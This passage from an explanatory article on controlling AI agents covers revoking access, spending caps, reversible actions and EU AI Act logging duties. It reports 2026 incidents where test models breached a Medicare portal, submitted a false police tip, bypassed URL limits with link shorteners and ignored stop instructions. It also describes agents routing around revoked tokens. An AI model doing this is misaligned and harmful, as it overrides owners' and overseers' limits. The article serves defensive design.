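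These duties wouldn't cover Mara's errand. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education and law enforcement among the high-risk areas in Annex III. Paying an electricity bill isn't one of them, though a system her bank used to decide whether to lend her money would be covered. Mara isn't a deployer either, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

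An employer's log could fall under the rules indirectly. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring and performance evaluation among the Annex III uses. If a company fed its agents' logs to an AI system that rates its staff, that system would probably be high-risk and need its own log.

The duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late. Both dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards won't move them automatically.

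Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agent makers replace models and add tools every few months, so many agents will probably lose the exemption soon, though the law doesn't specify whether a new model alone counts as a significant change. Once the rules apply, a company using a ChatGPT workspace agent to screen job applicants would have to copy OpenAI's export files into its own storage to meet the six-month minimum, because the files expire after 30 days.

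## Revoking access, capping losses and undoing actions

A good log may help Mara get her money back, but it doesn't stop the next payment. Suppose she sees on her phone at 14:05 that the assistant has just paid a stranger, and she wants to end its access. She has four ways to do this and may need more than one.

Expiry ends a credential at a time fixed in advance, and revocation withdraws it before then. Ending the session makes the bank stop accepting the cookie. Stopping the agent halts the software, so the model chooses no further actions. Each of these can leave something else running:

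| Control | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | One token, at the time written in it | A refresh token that fetches a new one; the browser session |
| Revocation | One token, ahead of time | The browser session; other tokens; services that haven't learned of the revocation |
| Ending the session | The cookie at one site | Tokens issued during the session; sessions at other sites |
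| Stopping the agent | New decisions by the model | Requests already sent; scheduled messages; sub-agents |

Suppose Mara revokes the assistant's payment token on her bank's website, but the assistant also has access to a browser tab in which she is logged in to the bank. Its next call to the payment interface fails with error 401, so it pays through the tab instead. This works because revoking the token did not invalidate her session cookie.

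Suppose Mara's assistant schedules an email to her accountant at 14:00, to be sent at 18:00, and Mara shuts the assistant down at 14:05. The mail service already has the message and still sends it at 18:00. As Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. Only the service that will carry out the request can cancel it. Sub-agents can also keep working after the agent that started them has changed its plan.

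Infosecurity Magazine recommends that organisations test a procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions. Halting should come first, because an agent that is still running can log in again while someone is revoking its tokens. Organisations should also look for anything the agent created that would remain in place after it is halted, such as a new payee, a mail forwarding rule or an extra access token.

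Access should often end even when nothing has gone wrong, because a token can easily remain valid after the job is done. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, including the completion or cancellation of a task, a change to the model or prompt, and signs of an injection. They also suggest distinguishing a suspended agent from a retired one, so that an organisation can cut off access quickly without deleting the agent's records.

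In a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells identity security software, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Some could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the agent's session, which is the situation Mara faces with her open tab. Nearly all (99.7%) reported having a formal policy on what data AI tools could access, but only about 51% checked access against policy in real time. Delinea profits from concern about these gaps, and the answers describe what people believe about their own systems, so the survey is better evidence that the problem is common than that the figure is exactly 42%.

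### How a service learns that access has ended

A revocation takes effect only when it reaches the service that accepts the token. The bank's payment interface can check a token locally, using its signature and expiry time. This is fast, but it does not detect that Mara revoked the token two minutes ago. If the interface instead queries the authorization server about the token at every request, the revocation takes effect at once, but each payment needs an extra message, and payments stop whenever the authorization server is down.

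Short token lifetimes are a compromise between the two. If tokens last five minutes and the authorization server won't issue new ones under a revoked grant, the assistant loses access within five minutes of revocation, even if the payment interface never checks for it. The server also has to cancel the refresh token, or the assistant will use it to get another access token. With five-minute tokens, an hour's work takes about twelve tokens instead of one.

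The other approach is to notify services when something changes. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a service subscribes to events from a login provider, which sends each event as a signed message. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines events such as "session revoked" and "credential change". If Mara used one login provider for her mail and several other services, she could withdraw the assistant's access through that provider, which would send each service an event identifying the session to end.

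Microsoft's login service for businesses uses continuous access evaluation, which can notify participating services of a problem while a token is still valid. Microsoft therefore lets those tokens last up to 28 hours instead of about one, though it warns that a notification can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. This is a good trade while notifications work, but if they fail, access that should have ended can continue for up to 28 hours. The receiving service also has to act on the notification, and ending a session doesn't stop an email already waiting to be sent.

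Mara's bank, electricity supplier and mail provider probably don't share a login provider, so nobody can notify all three of a revocation. Surapani and colleagues list how quickly organisations learn of one another's revocations as an unresolved question.

### A simple bound on the loss

The harm from a misbehaving agent depends on how fast it acts, how much each action can cost and how long it continues. If *r* is the number of actions per minute, *ℓ* the largest loss per action and *t* the number of minutes until someone has both noticed the problem and cut off access, then

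loss ≤ *r* × *ℓ* × *t*.

Suppose the bank's confirmation page keeps timing out, and each time the assistant concludes that the payment failed and sends another €84.20. It does this twice a minute. Mara notices after 30 minutes, and the assistant's access ends 15 minutes later, so *t* is 45. The bound is 2 × €84.20 × 45, or €7,578.

A daily spending cap *C* adds a second bound on the loss, *C* × *d*, where *d* is the number of calendar dates the trouble falls on. The lower of the two bounds applies. The table shows the most that could leave Mara's account, including the one payment she wanted. The last column assumes that the trouble lasts 24 hours and runs past midnight, so it falls on two dates.

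| Limit | Stopped after 45 minutes | Stopped after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | €7,578.00 | €242,496.00 |
| The bank's €5,000 a day | €4,967.80 | €9,935.60 |
| €100 a day for the assistant | €84.20 | €168.40 |

Mara's balance would run out long before €242,496, but a company's might not. A day's delay is also realistic. In Delinea's survey, respondents often said they took a day or longer to detect the most recent case of an AI tool accessing data outside its intended scope, and fewer than one in five caught it as it happened.

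The first bound describes a runaway loop better than an attack. If a thief gets the assistant to send €5,000 in a single payment, cutting *t* from 45 minutes to one minute would not reduce the loss. Only a limit on the payment amount or a check before the payment would help.

A daily cap does little to limit theft spread over many days. If the assistant pays a stranger €84.20 every day under a cap of €100 a day, and Mara notices only when the supplier's reminder arrives after 30 days, she has lost €2,526. A cap of €100 a month would have limited the loss to one payment, or two if the 30 days ran into a second month. A cap's period should therefore be at least as long as a problem is likely to go unnoticed.

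European Union rules require banks in the euro area to let customers cap their instant transfers, per day or per transaction. But that cap applies to Mara as well as her assistant, so a cap of €100 would stop her from paying her rent by instant transfer. A cap on the assistant's own token avoids this. It still wouldn't cover a card she has stored on the supplier's website, which the assistant could use without going through the bank's transfer system.

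### When permitted actions add up

A cap works only if one component counts everything that falls under it. Suppose the assistant hands the bill to a sub-agent with a limit of €100, then hands the same bill to a second sub-agent with the same limit because the first seems to have stalled. If both pay the €84.20, neither exceeds its limit, but the task costs €168.40.

Zhou and Zhang describe a remedy in which the system reserves part of a shared budget before each action. The first sub-agent reserves €84.20 of Mara's €100, which leaves €15.80, so the system refuses the second sub-agent's request. The system has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or both sub-agents could check at the same moment and find €100 available. If the bank reports that a payment failed, the money returns to the budget. If the connection drops before the bank answers, the reservation stays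 until someone has asked the bank what happened.

Ordinary payment software handles such dropped connections by keeping the same identifier across retries, so the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. This is less reliable with agents, because after a timeout an agent may try something different, such as splitting the €84.20 payment into two of €42.10 or paying by card, and the new requests no longer carry the old identifier. The reserved budget still blocks these requests as long as every payment route draws on it. With €84.20 reserved for the payment whose result is unknown, there isn't enough left for another €42.10.

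Splitting a large payment can also defeat an approval rule. If the assistant must ask Mara about any payment over €100, it can make fifty payments of €99 without asking. The total, €4,950, is still within the bank's daily limit.

Losses of information are harder to cap than losses of money, because amounts of money can be added up. Suppose Mara lets the assistant read her calendar, her mail and her electricity account. The calendar shows a trip from 12 to 19 December, a booking in her mail confirms that her whole family is going, and the bill gives her address. Each reading is harmless and permitted, but a burglar who saw a message combining them would know when the house will be empty.

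Surapani and colleagues compare this with a long-known database problem, in which someone can work out a protected fact from several queries that each look safe. They warn that the old defences, such as checking queries and adding noise to answers, don't carry over directly, because an agent combines information from many changing sources in ordinary language. They name limits on such aggregation and enforcement at the moment an agent uses a tool as the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. They mention query budgets, labels that track data, and human approval of sensitive conclusions as directions rather than settled answers.

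Zhou and Zhang's survey is somewhat more encouraging about actions than about information. It describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks each session's history, scope and budgets, and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that someone has written adequate restrictions and that the system decides on one action at a time. Deciding on one action at a time is an engineering matter, but adequate restrictions are difficult to write for information. Mara can set the assistant a €100 spending limit in advance, but she can hardly list every combination of facts that she would not want in one message.

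### Which actions can be undone

Controls also have to reflect what happens after a mistake. An action is reversible if undoing it restores the earlier state. It is compensable if a second action can make up for it, although the first still happened, and irreversible if neither is possible. In Mara's case:

| Action | Class | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the email to the accountant | Reversible | Let the assistant do it |
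| Move a message to the trash | Reversible until the service empties the trash | Block permanent deletion |
| Change the electricity tariff | Reversible until the change takes effect | Stage the change and notify Mara |
| Pay the supplier twice | Compensable, by a refund or a credit on the next bill | Spending cap and a check for duplicates |
| Pay a stranger | Irreversible in practice | Approval of the exact payment; a delay for new payees |
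| Send the receipt to the wrong person | Irreversible | Delayed sending; a list of allowed recipients |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Irreversible | Refuse |

How reversible an action is can depend on its circumstances. A transfer that the bank holds until the next morning can be reversed overnight. An instant transfer in euros reaches the recipient within ten seconds, and recovering the money then depends largely on the recipient's cooperation, even when the recipient is a thief.

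Delaying an action helps only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. Some mail programs let users cancel a message for 30 seconds after they send it, which helps someone who spots a typing error right away but not someone who takes 45 minutes to notice a problem. An hour's delay would give that person time to cancel. The delay also needs to be outside the control of the software sending the message, since software that can choose "send now" could remove it.

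Staging a change lets the user inspect it before it takes effect. The assistant could prepare a new tariff contract, show the old and new prices side by side, and leave the contract pending until the user accepts it or a deadline passes. If the deadline passes, making no change is safer here, because the user may never have opened the notification.

Backups make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible, provided that the agent's credentials can't also delete the backup. If the agent deletes a user's tax documents, the user can restore them from a backup. A backup doesn't help if the agent emails the documents to a stranger, because it can't make them private again.

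Compensating for an action is messier than undoing it. Programmers have long built lengthy transactions as "sagas", in which each step has a matching step that compensates for it. For Mara's errand, the saga might pair the payment with a refund request and the email with a correction. Zhou and Zhang object that agents also disclose information to outsiders, which no later step can take back. The compensating step can also be wrong. If the assistant asks the supplier to refund a payment that never arrived, the request confuses the supplier and Mara's bill is still unpaid. The assistant should find out what happened before it tries to repair anything.

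### The Medicare portal

Two incidents in 2026 show which of these controls would have mattered once an agent acted on a real website, although both involved agents that AI companies were testing or training rather than assistants in customers' sessions.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised and said that the company's models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes that statement at length, OpenAI was running an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to use published statistics to research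 government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. It ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the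 facts".

Neither revoking a credential nor capping spending would have prevented the break-in. According to OpenAI's email, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without a private account or password. A list of permitted websites probably wouldn't have helped either, because the portal also published the kind of statistics the task called for.

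If the agent had been permitted to read only saved copies of public pages, none of its requests would have reached the government's server. Limiting live access to ordinary requests for published reports might also have prevented the attack, but someone would have had to define those requests for each site. The surest fix was to repair the flaw in the portal that the attack depended on.

OpenAI evidently had enough of a record to reconstruct the event weeks later, so a fuller log would not have prevented it. An alert based on that record could have shortened the delay. The UK's AI Security Institute responded faster when one of its test agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to Infosecurity Magazine, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. However, an alert cannot protect a file that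 the agent has already read.

Early notice also matters because some of the damage can be counteracted. Services Australia couldn't erase the model's copies of its files, but it could replace any exposed credentials. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but said in its public statement of 28 September that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to replace its credentials during those 18 days.

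In another case from the same review, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system in the state of Victoria. Revoking the key would have stopped further queries made with it, but would not have recalled the statistics already retrieved.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in the tip form on a PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com page about an unsolved homicide, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, citing Anthropic's October report, adds that the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page,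 although the page described no suspect. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

The site flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The company ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones.

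The model's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The form was open to anyone, so there was no account to lock, token to revoke or session to end. A limit on submissions would not have helped, since a single submission was enough. The test needed a rule that let the model fill in a form but blocked the request that submits it. Such a rule would have taken little away from the test, because a completed draft shows nearly as well whether the model can use a form.

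A rule limiting where software can submit forms has to be enforced outside the prompt. In one evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it closed the copy by accident. In both cases, the submissions would have failed if the software had been able to send forms only to a practice copy.

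A better log could have led to the discovery in July instead of September. That might have spared the police some of the embarrassment, but the tip would still have been sent. The spam filter limited the damage, but it belonged to the recipient, so Anthropic could not have relied on it.

Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Blocking only one route is therefore risky. Several models, for example, used free link shorteners to get around limits on the length of the addresses they could open. A limit would catch this if it checked the address where the link finally leads, not just the one the model types.

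According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since built a classifier for its test environments that looks for attempts to aggressively probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This reduces *t* to almost zero for the attempts it recognises. The classifier might not have flagged the Philadelphia tip, because the model had been given web pages to work on and filled in the form in the ordinary way.

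Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This crude measure would have prevented the tip, but not every case in the report. In one case, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for internal work, outside any evaluation, when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives each visitor an access token. The model used a token to query the agency's database for data that normally costs money. Revoking that token wouldn't have stopped the model, because it could have got another from the dashboard. To prevent this, the agency would have to issue tokens that don't give access to the paid data.
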